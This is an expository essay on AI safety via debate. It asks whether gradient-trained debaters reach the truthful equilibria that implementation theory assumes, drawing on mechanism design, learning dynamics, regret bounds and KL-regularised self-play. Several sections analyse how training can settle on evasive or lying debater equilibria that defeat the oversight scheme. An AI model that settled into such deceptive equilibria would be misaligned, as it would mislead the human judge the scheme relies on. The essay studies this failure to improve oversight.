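# Do gradient-trained debaters reach the equilibria that implementation theory assumes?

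## How implementation theory turns a judging rule into a prediction

Implementation theory is the branch of economics that studies which collective decisions a set of rules can bring about when participants act in their own interest and know things the rule-maker does not. Suppose a town wants to build a bridge only if it is worth more to the households in total than it costs. Each household knows how much it values the bridge, but the planner does not, and every household would prefer that its neighbours paid. The planner cannot make anyone honest, but she can write rules that set who reports what and what follows from each combination of reports, and then work out how self-interested people will play them. Leo Hurwicz gave the field its formal basis in papers published in 1960 and 1972, and most of its best-known theorems date from the two decades after that.

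A version of the same problem arises in supervising AI systems, because a person often cannot tell whether a very capable system's answer is right. In one proposal, called debate, two AI systems argue about the answer in front of a judge, and whichever one the judge prefers is rewarded. The judge's rule makes the two systems players in a game. The argument for expecting truthful answers depends on how they play at an equilibrium of that game, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone. But developers train debaters by gradient updates rather than by computing an equilibrium. These updates are small repeated changes to a neural network's parameters in the direction that should raise its reward. Equilibrium reasoning therefore predicts how trained debaters will behave only if training ends at the kind of equilibrium the argument depends on.

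### Mechanisms, solution concepts and full implementation

Maskin and Sjostrom (2002), in *Implementation Theory*, start from a set of outcomes, a set of players and a set of possible states of the world. A state θ specifies what the players know and the planner does not, above all how each player ranks the outcomes. A *social choice rule* F lists the outcomes F(θ) that the planner wants in each state. A *mechanism* Γ gives each player a set of messages and has an outcome function that turns every combination of messages into an outcome. When the players are AI debaters, the mechanism is the judging rule, and the outcome includes each debater's reward. The planner must fix the mechanism before she knows the state, so the same rules must work in every state.

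Predicting the outcome of a game requires both its rules and a *solution concept*, which specifies which plays to expect. Nash equilibrium is the best-known solution concept. Let S(Γ, θ) be the set of outcomes that can occur in state θ if the players behave as concept S requires. The mechanism Γ *fully implements* F under S when S(Γ, θ) = F(θ) in every state.

The equality combines two demands that Maskin (1999), in *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality*, lists separately: every wanted outcome can arise from equilibrium play, and equilibrium play never produces an unwanted one. The second is harder to meet. Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, illustrate this with a mechanism in which everybody announces the state. If all the announcements agree, the planner carries out what the rule prescribes for the announced state; if they differ, everyone gets something bad.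 Any unanimous announcement, true or false, is then an equilibrium, because anyone who deviates alone triggers the bad outcome. Similarly, a proof that honest debate is *an* equilibrium does not rule out that trained debaters settle into a different one.

### Debate as a mechanism whose outcome function is the judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the basic proposal. Both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and each debater maximises its probability of winning. In the terms above, the answers and statements are the messages, the judge is the outcome function, and the social choice rule selects the true and useful answer.

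The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose the debaters are asked how many primes lie below an enormous number. Alice gives a total and separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half-counts is wrong too, and Bob names it. Alice then splits that half in the same way, Bob names a wrong quarter, and so on until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. A range of 2ⁿ numbers takes about n rounds. Alice's best opening is the truth, because Bob then has no wrong count to name. The judge only has to add, subtract and check one number. Irving and colleagues generalise this into a theorem that optimal play in debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, using a judge whose running time grows only polynomially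 with the length of the question. If the same judge checks a single submitted answer with no opponent to attack it, it can settle only problems in NP.

Debate differs from the standard economic model in how the state affects the game. In the standard model, the state affects players' preferences. A household that values the bridge more behaves differently under the same rules, and the planner has no other evidence of the state. For that reason, as Maskin and Sjostrom point out, whenever an implementable rule prescribes different outcomes in two states, some player must rank some pair of outcomes differently in them. Debaters rank outcomes the same way in every state because each wants to win. If the judge could check nothing they said, they would face the same game whatever the truth was, and no solution concept could make the verdict depend on the truth. Debate avoids this problem because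 the truth affects the outcome function. The judge can test the last number for primality, or look at a part of an image that a debater reveals. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin flip, where two agents cannot usefully debate whether the coin landed heads if the judge never sees it.

They also separate their theorem, which concerns optimal play, from their hopes about training. If lying is harder than refuting lies, they hope that both debaters try to tell the truth in all Nash equilibria, and that some form of gradient descent can find approximate Nash equilibria through self-play (training a model against copies of itself). They also hope that training stays stable near those equilibria, but they describe how it might not. Agents could learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty because they no longer meet any, and then lose when a fluctuation makes an opponent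 dishonest. The research agenda *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) instead requires developers to train the debating agent so that it converges to a Nash equilibrium in which both copies try to help the user.

Later theory made the claim about optimal play more precise but did not close this gap. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines the first player's payoff as the probability that the verifier accepts, and the second player's as one minus that probability. When the claim under debate is true, the first player has a strategy, computable within a stated time limit, that guarantees at least a fixed payoff c against any opponent. The paper offers this result as a justification for self-play training, but the result establishes only that such a strategy exists. Predicting what trained models will do requires the further assumption that self-play finds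 one.

### What each assumption about play buys

The least demanding assumption is that players use *dominant strategies*, which are best for them whatever the others do, so they don't need to predict anyone else's behaviour. Very few rules can be implemented this way. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 considered rules that pick one outcome per state and can pick at least three different outcomes overall, with players free to rank a finite set of outcomes in any strict order. They proved that truthful reporting is dominant for every player under such a rule only if the rule is dictatorial, meaning that one fixed player always gets her favourite among the outcomes the rule can pick. Majority voting between two options avoids this problem. So can payments, if each player's payoff is her value for the decision plus her money. Suitable payments then make honesty dominant, though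 they generally do not sum to zero.

Nash equilibrium assumes more, that each player's strategy is a best response to what the others actually do. Any rule that a mechanism fully implements in Nash equilibrium must satisfy a condition now called Maskin monotonicity. If the rule accepts outcome *a* in one state, and *a* does not fall relative to any other outcome in any player's ranking when the state changes, then the rule must still accept *a*. This is because the messages that produced *a* in equilibrium are still an equilibrium in the new state, since no player has come to prefer anything she could get by deviating. Full implementation requires the rule to accept every equilibrium outcome, so it must accept *a*.

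Monotonicity is often more restrictive than it sounds, as Moore and Repullo show by again using the bridge example. Suppose each household is at first willing to pay 1, and then one household's willingness to pay rises to 100 while the bridge remains worth building. Monotonicity forbids charging that household more than before, so a rule that ties contributions to benefits violates the condition.

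Maskin also showed that monotonicity is sufficient when there are at least three players and the rule satisfies *no veto power*, which requires it to accept any outcome that all players, or all but one, rank first. In his construction, every player reports a state and an outcome. If all but one agree, the dissenter can obtain only outcomes that she would like no better than the agreed one if the others' reported state were true. Somebody can therefore gain by objecting when the consensus is false, but nobody can when it is true.

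Two limits on the Nash result matter for debate, which usually has two players and one verdict. Both assume that players may hold any strict ranking of the outcomes. First, when there are at least three possible outcomes, a rule that picks a single outcome in each state is Nash-implementable only if it is dictatorial. Second, with two players, the same holds for any rule that never picks an outcome when both players prefer another. Two-player mechanisms are difficult because, when the reports differ, nobody can tell which player departed from the truth. Most of these problems disappear in economies with divisible goods, where preferences are less varied.

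*Subgame-perfect equilibrium* also requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history of play, including histories those strategies never reach. Moore and Repullo use this requirement in mechanisms played in stages. Their simplest example has two states, L and C, and player 1 prefers the outcome meant for C in both. Player 1 announces a state. Announcing L ends the game with L's outcome. If player 1 announces C, player 2 either agrees, which gives C's outcome, or challenges, which makes player 1 choose between two other options, x and y. In state L, player 1 would choose y, which player 2 prefers to C's outcome, so player 2 would challenge a false announcement of C and leave player 1 worse off than if player 1 had announced L. In state C, player 1 would choose x, which player 2 likes less than C's outcome, so player 2 would not challenge.

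If we ignore the order of moves, state L has a bad Nash equilibrium in which player 1 announces C and threatens to pick x if challenged, so player 2 stays quiet. Subgame perfection rules this out because player 1 would not pick x. Moore and Repullo use this approach to implement any single-valued rule with three or more players in "economic" settings, where everybody wants some divisible good, such as money. The approach also works with two players if the mechanism can destroy enough of that good.

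However, Aghion, Fudenberg and Holden show in *Subgame Perfect Implementation with Almost Perfect Information and the Holdup Problem* that such mechanisms may fail to produce even approximately truthful reports when the players' information differs slightly, and that this failure can persist as the difference shrinks towards zero.

*Iterated dominance* deletes every dominated strategy, then repeats the process on the smaller game until nothing more can be deleted. The strict version deletes a strategy if some alternative is better whatever the other players do. The weak version also deletes a strategy if some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. Abreu and Matsushima (1992), in *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*, proved that with three or more players, and under very weak restrictions on preferences, the strict version *virtually* implements any single-valued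 rule, meaning that the wanted outcome occurs with probability as close to one as the planner likes. Their mechanisms are finite and avoid devices that much of the earlier literature relied on, such as contests won by whoever names the highest integer. In a companion result of 1994, they achieved exact implementation, but this required small fines and the weak version of elimination, which may take many rounds. Something like money seems unavoidable, since *A New Necessary Condition for Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies* derives a condition implying that results of this type need their assumptions about a money-like good.

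Stronger assumptions about how players behave let a designer implement more rules, as in the move from dominant strategies to Nash equilibrium to subgame-perfect equilibrium. A stricter solution concept allows fewer plays, so the designer has fewer bad ones to rule out. Maskin and Sjostrom add that this is usually but not always true, since a refinement can also eliminate the good equilibrium.

Abreu and Matsushima's 1992 theorem is an exception to the pattern. Iterated *strict* dominance is a weaker assumption than Nash equilibrium, because it never deletes a strategy that some Nash equilibrium uses, yet it is enough to implement nearly every rule. But the designer must use lotteries over outcomes, accept a small chance of the wrong result, and have at least three players.

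### The inclusion test

Maskin and Sjostrom remark that a planner can't choose a solution concept just because it makes her theorem work; the concept has to suit the people and the mechanism. For trained debaters, the training process determines which concept is suitable. Let T(Γ, θ) be the set of outcomes in which training can end, given the judging rule Γ, the state θ, the learning rule and the starting networks. An implementation theorem for concept S proves that S(Γ, θ) = F(θ), where S(Γ, θ) is the set of outcomes the concept allows and F(θ) is the set the designer wants. The theorem predicts the behavior of trained debaters only if T(Γ, θ) lies inside S(Γ, θ), in which case every outcome training can produce is one the designer wanted. If some training outcomes fall outside S(Γ, θ), the theorem doesn't apply to the debaters that reach them, even if its proof is correct.

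A strong solution concept such as subgame perfection makes S(Γ, θ) small. This makes many rules implementable, but it also makes the inclusion test harder for training to pass. A weak concept makes the set larger and the test easier, but it supports fewer rules unless the designer can use lotteries and tolerate a small chance of the wrong result. To pass, every outcome that training reaches must be in S(Γ, θ), but training need not reach all the outcomes in the set. Training that fails the test may still reach a wanted outcome for reasons the theorem does not cover.

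The closest precedent is Cabrales and Ponti (2000), *Implementation, Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies and Evolutionary Dynamics*. In their definition, a mechanism *dynamically implements* a rule if, for every state and every learning process in a given class, the limiting outcomes are the ones the rule prescribes. They then examine a mechanism in which only truth-telling survives one round of eliminating weakly dominated strategies and one round of eliminating strictly dominated ones. Players who move straight to best replies end up telling the truth, but when the dynamics only require that better-performing strategies grow faster, play can end in untruthful Nash equilibria, even if every message starts with positive probability. The same judging rule can therefore succeed under one learning rule and fail under another, so a claim that "debate works in equilibrium" is incomplete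 unless it specifies the learning rule.

Cabrales and Serrano (2011), in *Implementation in adaptive better-response dynamics*, ask which rules can be implemented when players only move gradually towards better responses. Their necessary condition is a close variant of Maskin monotonicity, the necessary condition for Nash implementation. So, at least for this kind of learning, many of the additional rules that stronger solution concepts can implement are lost.

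Economists have long had reservations about this kind of exercise because a rational player would notice the others adjusting naively and exploit them. This concern carries less weight here because a network whose parameters change by a fixed update rule does adjust this way, and the aim is to predict that adjustment.

### An example game

A small game shows how much the prediction depends on the solution concept. The first debater can give an evasive answer or a full, honest one. An evasive answer ends the game, with a payoff of 1 to the first debater and 2 to its opponent. After an honest answer, the opponent can concede, which gives the first debater 2 and the opponent 1, or attack with a long, obfuscating argument, which leaves both with 0. The desired outcome is an honest answer followed by a concession. The table lists the first debater's payoff first.

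| | Opponent would concede | Opponent would attack |
|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Evade | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

The game has the same structure as the market-entry game that Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) use to introduce subgame perfection in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*. In that game, a firm decides whether to enter a market, and if it enters, the incumbent can fight a ruinous price war or cooperate.

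Backward induction starts with the opponent's move. After an honest answer, the opponent gets 1 from conceding and 0 from attacking, so it concedes. The first debater expects this, so it answers honestly and gets 2 instead of 1. An honest answer followed by a concession is therefore the only subgame-perfect outcome.

We can also ignore the order of moves and look for Nash equilibria. Let q be the probability that the opponent would attack an honest answer. The first debater gets 2(1 − q) from honesty and 1 from evasion, so evading is a best response whenever q is at least one half. The opponent has no reason to change its plan either, because it never gets to move against an evasive debater and its payoff is 2 whatever it planned. There is therefore a range of bad equilibria beside the good one, in which the first debater evades because of an attack that never takes place. The good equilibrium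 is strict, meaning that either player would get a lower payoff by changing strategy alone. The bad ones are not strict, because the opponent could change its plan and still get 2.

Eliminating dominated strategies gives different results under strict and weak dominance. Strict dominance removes nothing, because neither player has a strategy that does better in every case. Honesty beats evasion if the opponent would concede but loses to it if the opponent would attack. Conceding beats attacking after an honest answer but only ties with it after an evasive one. Weak dominance allows such ties, so it removes "attack". Honesty then yields 2 and evasion yields 1, so "evade" is removed too, leaving only honest-then-concede.

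The same judging rule fully implements the desired outcome under subgame-perfect equilibrium and iterated weak dominance, but not under Nash equilibrium or iterated strict dominance. Which result applies to trained debaters depends on whether learning can settle at one of the evasive equilibria. It might, because an opponent that rarely sees an honest answer has few chances to learn that attacking one is a mistake.

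### Win-lose debates and mechanisms that fine

The basic debate proposal is a *zero-sum* game and the example is not, which affects which theorems are available. In the basic proposal, each debater maximises its chance of winning, so the two payoffs always add up to one, and whatever one debater gains the other loses. Subtracting one half from each payoff makes the sum zero without changing the incentives. In the example, the payoffs add up to 3 when the first debater evades or the opponent concedes, and to 0 after an attack.

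Most implementation mechanisms, like the example, discipline players by fining or paying them. Maskin and Sjostrom describe a two-player mechanism in which both players announce the state. If they agree, the game ends with the outcome that the rule prescribes. If they disagree, the mechanism selects a player who ranks a certain pair of options differently in the two announced states. He picks one of the pair and pays a fine either way. His choice shows which announcement was true. The other player collects a bonus if the choice confirms her announcement and pays a fine if it does not. If the fine and bonus are large enough, both players announce the truth in every subgame-perfect equilibrium.

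This mechanism depends on the threat of punishing both players for disagreeing. The judge in plain debate can't make that threat, because the judge can only declare a winner and no verdict is bad for both debaters. Plain debate instead has a guarantee of the kind stated in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, that the debater defending the truth can secure a minimum payoff against any opponent. A designer can restore the threat by penalizing both debaters for length or rewarding both for settling early, but the game is then no longer zero-sum.

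## Gradient training as a learning rule

To apply the inclusion test, we need a description of training precise enough to work out where it can end. Game theorists have studied many *learning rules*, procedures for changing a strategy in response to past payoffs, and know where some of these rules lead. Gradient training resembles several of them but matches none exactly.

### The training loop

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) describe a complete training loop that they ran at Google DeepMind. Each round starts with a mathematics question. One debater, Alice, writes a solution, and the other, Bob, writes a critique. A weaker language model with fixed weights reads the exchange and votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is correct. Alice's reward is the fraction r of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r. The training algorithm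 then adjusts the debaters' weights to make high-scoring statements more likely.

The algorithm assigns credit to individual statements by comparing alternatives from the same position. It picks one turn at random, generates the debate once up to that turn, then samples several versions of the turn and continues the debate from each one to a verdict. Only these versions contribute to the gradient. If the chosen turn is Bob's, every sampled critique responds to the same solution, so differences in reward come from the critiques and the judge's randomness. The rewards also include penalties for overlong critiques and badly formatted output, so even this debate is not exactly constant-sum.

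Alice and Bob are a single network with two different prompts. Roughly half of each batch trains each role, and both halves change the shared weights in the same step. Each role's reward affects the weights only through the words written in that role. If the algorithm instead followed the gradient of the two verdict rewards added together, the weights would not change, because the rewards always add up to one. The two halves can still pull the weights in different directions, and Kenton and colleagues warn that the roles may interfere with each other's learning. Separate networks would avoid this but double the memory needed. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) uses separate networks on a summarisation task, one as leader and the other as follower.

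The timing of updates also matters. With simultaneous updates, each side adjusts to the opponent's current policy, which is the opponent's probability of making each possible statement. With alternating updates, the side that updates second adjusts to the first side's new policy. If one side updates many times for each update of the other, it comes close to a best response every time, and training starts to resemble a game in which the slower side commits first.

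### From Hedge to policy gradients

The standard learning rules are easiest to compare at a single position in a debate, with a finite list of moves. Let π(a) be the probability of move a, u(a) its expected reward against the opponent's current policy, and ū the player's average reward. The move's *advantage* is u(a) − ū. A softmax policy stores a number y(a), called a logit, for each move and sets π(a) proportional to exp(y(a)). The learning rate η sets the size of each step.

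| Rule | Update |
|---|---|
| Fictitious play | play the move with the highest total reward against all the opponent's past moves |
| Multiplicative weights (Hedge) | new π(a) = π(a) · exp(η u(a)) / Z |
| Replicator dynamics | dπ(a)/dt = π(a) · [u(a) − ū] |
| Softmax policy gradient | new y(a) = y(a) + η π(a) · [u(a) − ū] |

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one. When η is small, exp(η u(a)) is about 1 + η u(a) and Z is about 1 + η ū, so Hedge changes π(a) by about η π(a)[u(a) − ū] in each round. Dividing by η and letting η go to zero gives the replicator equation. In *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization*, Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2014) derive the same equation in continuous time by letting each move's logit grow at a rate equal to its payoff.

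Softmax policy gradient has an extra factor of π(a), because raising the logit of a move the player almost never makes barely changes the player's average reward. Natural policy gradient measures step size by the change in the probabilities instead of the logits, which removes this factor. It multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix F, which for a softmax policy is diag(π) − ππᵀ. The ordinary gradient is Fu, where u is the vector of payoffs, so multiplying by the inverse leaves u, apart from a constant that shifts every logit equally without affecting the probabilities. Each logit therefore rises by η u(a), which multiplies each probability by exp(η u(a)) before rescaling.

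This update is Hedge, as *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) points out. As η shrinks to zero, it becomes the continuous-time replicator dynamics, and *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes the ordinary softmax gradient as a "warped" version of the same dynamics. As η grows without limit, natural policy gradient jumps to the best reply to the opponent's current policy.

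### Why rare good moves recover slowly

Suppose a debater has two possible replies and uses the better one, which earns 1 more, with probability p = 0.01. Under the replicator, that probability grows at rate p(1 − p), or about 0.0099. Under softmax policy gradient, the better reply's logit rises at rate p(1 − p) and the other's falls at the same rate, so the better reply's logit rises relative to the other's at 2p(1 − p). Its probability grows at p(1 − p) times that rate, which is 2p²(1 − p)², or about 0.0002.

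With fixed payoffs and a learning rate of 1, a better reply that starts at 1% reaches 50% after about 4.6 units of time under the replicator and 54 under softmax gradient. If it starts at one in ten thousand, the times are about 9 and 5,000. A higher learning rate doesn't remove the mismatch, because a rate that matched the replicator's speed at 1% would make softmax gradient about 25 times faster than the replicator at 50%.

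Against a fixed environment, this only delays learning. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that a single learner's shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates. But an opponent that is also learning can change which reply is better before the rare reply's probability has recovered.

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates the problem in matching pennies, where the learner wins if the two coins match. The opponent shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. However long the game lasts, Hedge does almost as well as always playing tails, the best fixed choice in hindsight. Softmax gradient falls further behind as the game gets longer. If the learner also has a third move that always forfeits, the shortfall grows in proportion to the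 number of rounds, because the learner has almost stopped playing tails by the time the opponent switches to it.

Language-model training seems to share this weakness. A common method, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models GRPO as a "replicator flow", but its equation applies the softmax conversion twice, as ordinary policy gradient does, while the replicator applies it once. Many versions of GRPO also divide the relative reward by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the better reply always wins and the other always loses, that standard deviation is about 0.1 in a large group, so dividing by it raises the growth rate tenfold to 0.002, which is still a fifth of the replicator's rate.

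The problem is worse because groups are usually small. If each sample succeeds with probability p, *I-SDPO* (2026) notes, a group of K samples contains no success with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. All the rewards are then equal and the gradient vanishes. With p = 0.01 and 16 samples, this happens 85% of the time. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that a correct answer much rarer than 1/K usually goes unsampled and loses probability as other answers gain it. When a success is sampled, *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that the update may be noisy because it rests on that one example. These papers study models rewarded for correct answers, but the same sampling odds apply to a debater's rare good replies.

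Switching from softmax gradient to a replicator-style update increases variance, as Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) show in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*. This happens because a learner that sees only the reward of the move it made must divide that reward by the move's probability to get an unbiased estimate of u(a). A move with a 1% probability then contributes a hundred times its reward when it is played and nothing otherwise. In softmax gradient, the extra factor of π(a) cancels this division.

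### Regret and the equilibria it leads to

Many guarantees about learning in games concern *regret*, the amount by which a player could have done better in hindsight. *External regret* compares the player's total reward with that of the best single move used in every round. *Swap regret* lets the comparison pick a replacement for each move and apply it wherever the player used that move. In symbols, with uₜ and πₜ the payoffs and probabilities in round t:

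- external regret = maxₐ Σₜ uₜ(a) − Σₜ Σₐ πₜ(a) uₜ(a)
- swap regret = max over σ of Σₜ Σₐ πₜ(a) [uₜ(σ(a)) − uₜ(a)], where σ assigns a replacement to every move

For example, suppose two kinds of question come up equally often. A debater uses argument A on the first kind and B on the second, and earns 2 each time. A and B would each earn 0 on the other kind. Argument C would earn 3 on the first kind and 0 on the second. No single argument used on every question would average more than 1.5, so the debater has no external regret. But the debater would have averaged 2.5 by using C wherever it used A, so its swap regret is 0.5 per round.

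If every player's external regret per round goes to zero, the distribution of joint moves played so far approaches the set of *coarse correlated equilibria*, the joint distributions in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed move. If every player's swap regret per round goes to zero, it approaches the smaller set of *correlated equilibria*, in which no player would gain by switching moves even after learning which move the distribution assigns them.

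Both sets allow the players' moves to be correlated, which Nash equilibrium does not. In two-player zero-sum games, low external regret is enough to bring the players' average strategies to a Nash equilibrium, but in other games coarse correlated equilibrium is a much weaker prediction. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) shows that a coarse correlated equilibrium can include strictly dominated moves.

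The stronger guarantee is hard to get in debate because there are so many possible statements. *The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) uses AI debate as a motivating example. With N moves and T rounds, the best external-regret bounds grow like √(T log N), while a standard swap-regret bound grows like √(TN log N). If each move is a 100-token statement from a 50,000-token vocabulary, N is about 10⁴⁷⁰. Ignoring constants, the external-regret bound falls to 0.1 per round after about 100,000 rounds, while the swap-regret bound takes more than 10⁴⁷⁰ rounds.

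Buzaglo and colleagues avoid the dependence on N when a small hidden set of moves always beats every move outside it, as coherent arguments might beat gibberish. But their algorithm uses a routine that finds the best reply among all N moves, which gradient training lacks.

### What "convergence" can mean

A rule's *time average* can settle even when its *last iterate*, the policy at the end of training, does not. In rock-paper-scissors, replicator play circles the equilibrium forever while its average approaches it. Hennes and colleagues find that in a biased version of the game, softmax gradient's average misses the equilibrium too. Developers normally deploy one late set of weights, so a theorem about averages doesn't describe the system they release. Averaging the weights does not average the behaviour, so to deploy the average policy, developers would have to save checkpoints throughout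 training and draw one at random for each debate. A regret guarantee doesn't ensure convergence to an equilibrium either. *Adaptive learning in continuous games* (Hsieh, Antonakopoulos and Mertikopoulos, 2021) reports that no-regret algorithms may reach an equilibrium, cycle or behave chaotically, depending on how they are tuned.

Convergence can also be local or global. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm show that every strict Nash equilibrium attracts replicator play that starts close enough to it. In the game of honest and evasive answers, an honest answer followed by a concession is a strict equilibrium, so debaters that start near it will reach it. The theorem does not cover debaters that start out evasive.

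Exact convergence is rare in practice, so researchers measure how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium. A common measure, NashConv, adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response, and is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. Policies with low scores can still behave differently. Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, trained players on games small enough to solve exactly. In one game, the median score was 0.0007, but the probability of a certain move had a standard deviation of about 0.10 across runs. The score is hard to measure for language models because testers have to train an opponent to exploit the debater, and if that opponent fails, a better one might still have succeeded.

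The discussion so far concerns policies that change over training. Debaters can also converge within one debate, by coming to agree while their weights stay fixed. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains a single model to weigh rival answers in exchanges of this kind. Agreement at the end of a debate doesn't show that another training step would leave the policy unchanged. Stable win rates don't show this either, since both sides may be changing at once. Kenton and colleagues therefore also test each checkpoint against earlier and later versions of its opponent.

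### Where real training departs from the theory

Hedge's regret bounds do not apply to a language model. The bounds assume a table with a separate entry for every move in every position, and feedback on the reward that every move would have received. A language model uses the same weights in every position, so making one critique more likely also changes what the model writes in other debates. It also receives rewards only for the statements it sampled.

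*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* describes what its algorithm loses in the move from the tabular setting to a language model. The tabular algorithm sums over all responses, which is impossible when a response can be any sequence of tokens. The language-model version compares one sampled pair per prompt and takes one noisy gradient step. The judge adds more noise. If each of eight independent votes is equally likely to go either way, the reward has a standard deviation of about 0.18 around its true value of 0.5.

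Sharing weights doesn't necessarily change where training ends. In a simplified poker game, Leal found that a network with 770 parameters reached nearly the same strategies as a table did. This is only mildly reassuring because the game has few decisions.

### The reference-model penalty

Developers often penalise a language model for drifting from a *reference model*, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The debater then maximises its expected reward minus β · KL(π‖π_ref), where π_ref is the reference model's policy, KL measures how far the debater's policy π has moved from it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Because this penalty alters the payoffs, it changes where training can settle. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) explains that natural policy gradient also contains a KL term, but that term penalises distance from the *previous* policy,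 so it limits the size of each step without changing where training can settle.

With the penalty, the best reply to a given opponent has π(a) proportional to π_ref(a) · exp(u(a)/β). Suppose again that a reply earns 1 more than the alternative, and that the reference model uses it 1% of the time. With β = 0.1 the debater ends up using it more than 99% of the time, but with β = 0.5 only about 7% of the time. Any reply the reference model might give keeps some probability, even if it is dominated.

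The penalty can help training converge. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) proves a last-iterate guarantee for a form of self-play with such a penalty. But the resulting policy solves the penalised game and may not be an equilibrium of the original. When Leal kept the reference fixed at a policy away from equilibrium, the players could still gain 0.08 to 0.25 in total by switching to best responses in the original game. When the reference started at an equilibrium, the median gain was below 0.0001, whether the reference then stayed fixed or moved periodically to the current policy. Where a game had many equilibria, the initial reference largely determined which one the players reached.

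In the game of honest and evasive answers, the reference model can determine whether the debaters end up honest, even when the judging rule stays the same. With β = 0.5 for both players and a reference model that chooses evenly between the two moves in each role, the penalised game has a single equilibrium, in which the first debater is honest 79% of the time and the opponent would concede 83% of the time. If the reference model is instead honest only 10% of the time and would concede only 10% of the time, the game again has a single equilibrium, but the first debater is honest only 2% of the time.

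## Two-player zero-sum debates and Nash equilibrium

Learning theory has its strongest results for win-lose debates, where the two debaters' chances of winning add up to one. If both debaters use a suitable learning rule, their average strategies provably approach a Nash equilibrium. The guarantee covers the average over all of training, but developers normally deploy the last policy. It also requires that the possible moves be few enough to enumerate and that payoffs be linear in what the learner adjusts, and language models meet neither condition.

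### The value of a debate

Let u(x, y) be the first debater's probability of winning when it plays x and its opponent plays y. Here x and y are *mixed strategies*, probability distributions over complete plans for arguing. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that

max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of u(x, y)].

The left side is the payoff the first debater can guarantee itself if the opponent knows its strategy and replies as well as possible. The right side is the lowest payoff the opponent can hold the first debater to if the opponent has to reveal its strategy first. By the theorem, the two sides are equal, and this number is called the *value* of the game. The Nash equilibria are exactly the pairs of strategies that solve this problem, as Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) recall in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*,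 and each player's payoff is the same in all of them.

In a two-player zero-sum game, each player gets the same expected payoff in every equilibrium, which removes part of the difficulty with full implementation. If the honest side can guarantee a winning probability of c, it wins at least that often in every equilibrium. In the game of honest and evasive answers, by contrast, the first debater got 2 in the good equilibrium and 1 in the bad ones.

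The value of the game fixes how often each debater wins in equilibrium, but not what the debaters say. Suppose each debater chooses between a true and a false answer. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one is honest, the honest one wins with probability ½ + m, where m is the edge the judge gives honesty. The value is ½ for any m because the game is symmetric. The only equilibrium has both debaters telling the truth when m is positive, and both lying when m is negative. When m is zero, every pair of strategies is an equilibrium, including one where both always lie.

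A small edge also makes *approximate* equilibrium a weak guarantee. If the debaters lie with probabilities q and r, the first wins with probability ½ + m(r − q). The first could gain mq by becoming fully honest, and the second could gain mr. With m = 0.05, both debaters can lie a fifth of the time and their possible gains still add up to only 0.02.

### Why average play approaches equilibrium

The oldest convergence result concerns fictitious play, in which each player chooses the best reply to all the opponent's moves so far. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in any finite two-player zero-sum game, the frequencies with which the players use their moves approach equilibrium. Her proof gives a very slow rate. If the players have a and b moves, the bound shrinks like t^(−1/(a+b−2)) after t rounds, so with ten moves each, halving the bound takes about 262,000 times as many rounds.

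Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire gave a much faster route in 1999, which works for any learning rule with low external regret. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose that the players use strategies xₜ and yₜ in round t, with averages x̄ and ȳ over T rounds. Their total regrets are

- R₁ = maxₓ Σₜ u(x, yₜ) − Σₜ u(xₜ, yₜ) for the first debater
- R₂ = Σₜ u(xₜ, yₜ) − min_y Σₜ u(xₜ, y) for its opponent.

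Expected payoffs are linear in each player's probabilities, so Σₜ u(x, yₜ) equals T · u(x, ȳ), and Σₜ u(xₜ, y) equals T · u(x̄, y). Adding the two regrets cancels the payoffs that the players actually received, which leaves

(R₁ + R₂)/T = maxₓ u(x, ȳ) − min_y u(x̄, y).

The right side, known as the *duality gap*, is the NashConv score of the average strategies. If each player's regret per round is at most ε, the gap is at most 2ε. With N moves and T rounds, Hedge's regret per round is at most √(ln N / 2T) if its step size is chosen to suit T. With 1,000 moves, about 140,000 rounds are enough to reduce the gap to 0.01. The argument also proves the minimax theorem, because the two sides of von Neumann's equation differ by at most the gap, which goes to zero as T grows.

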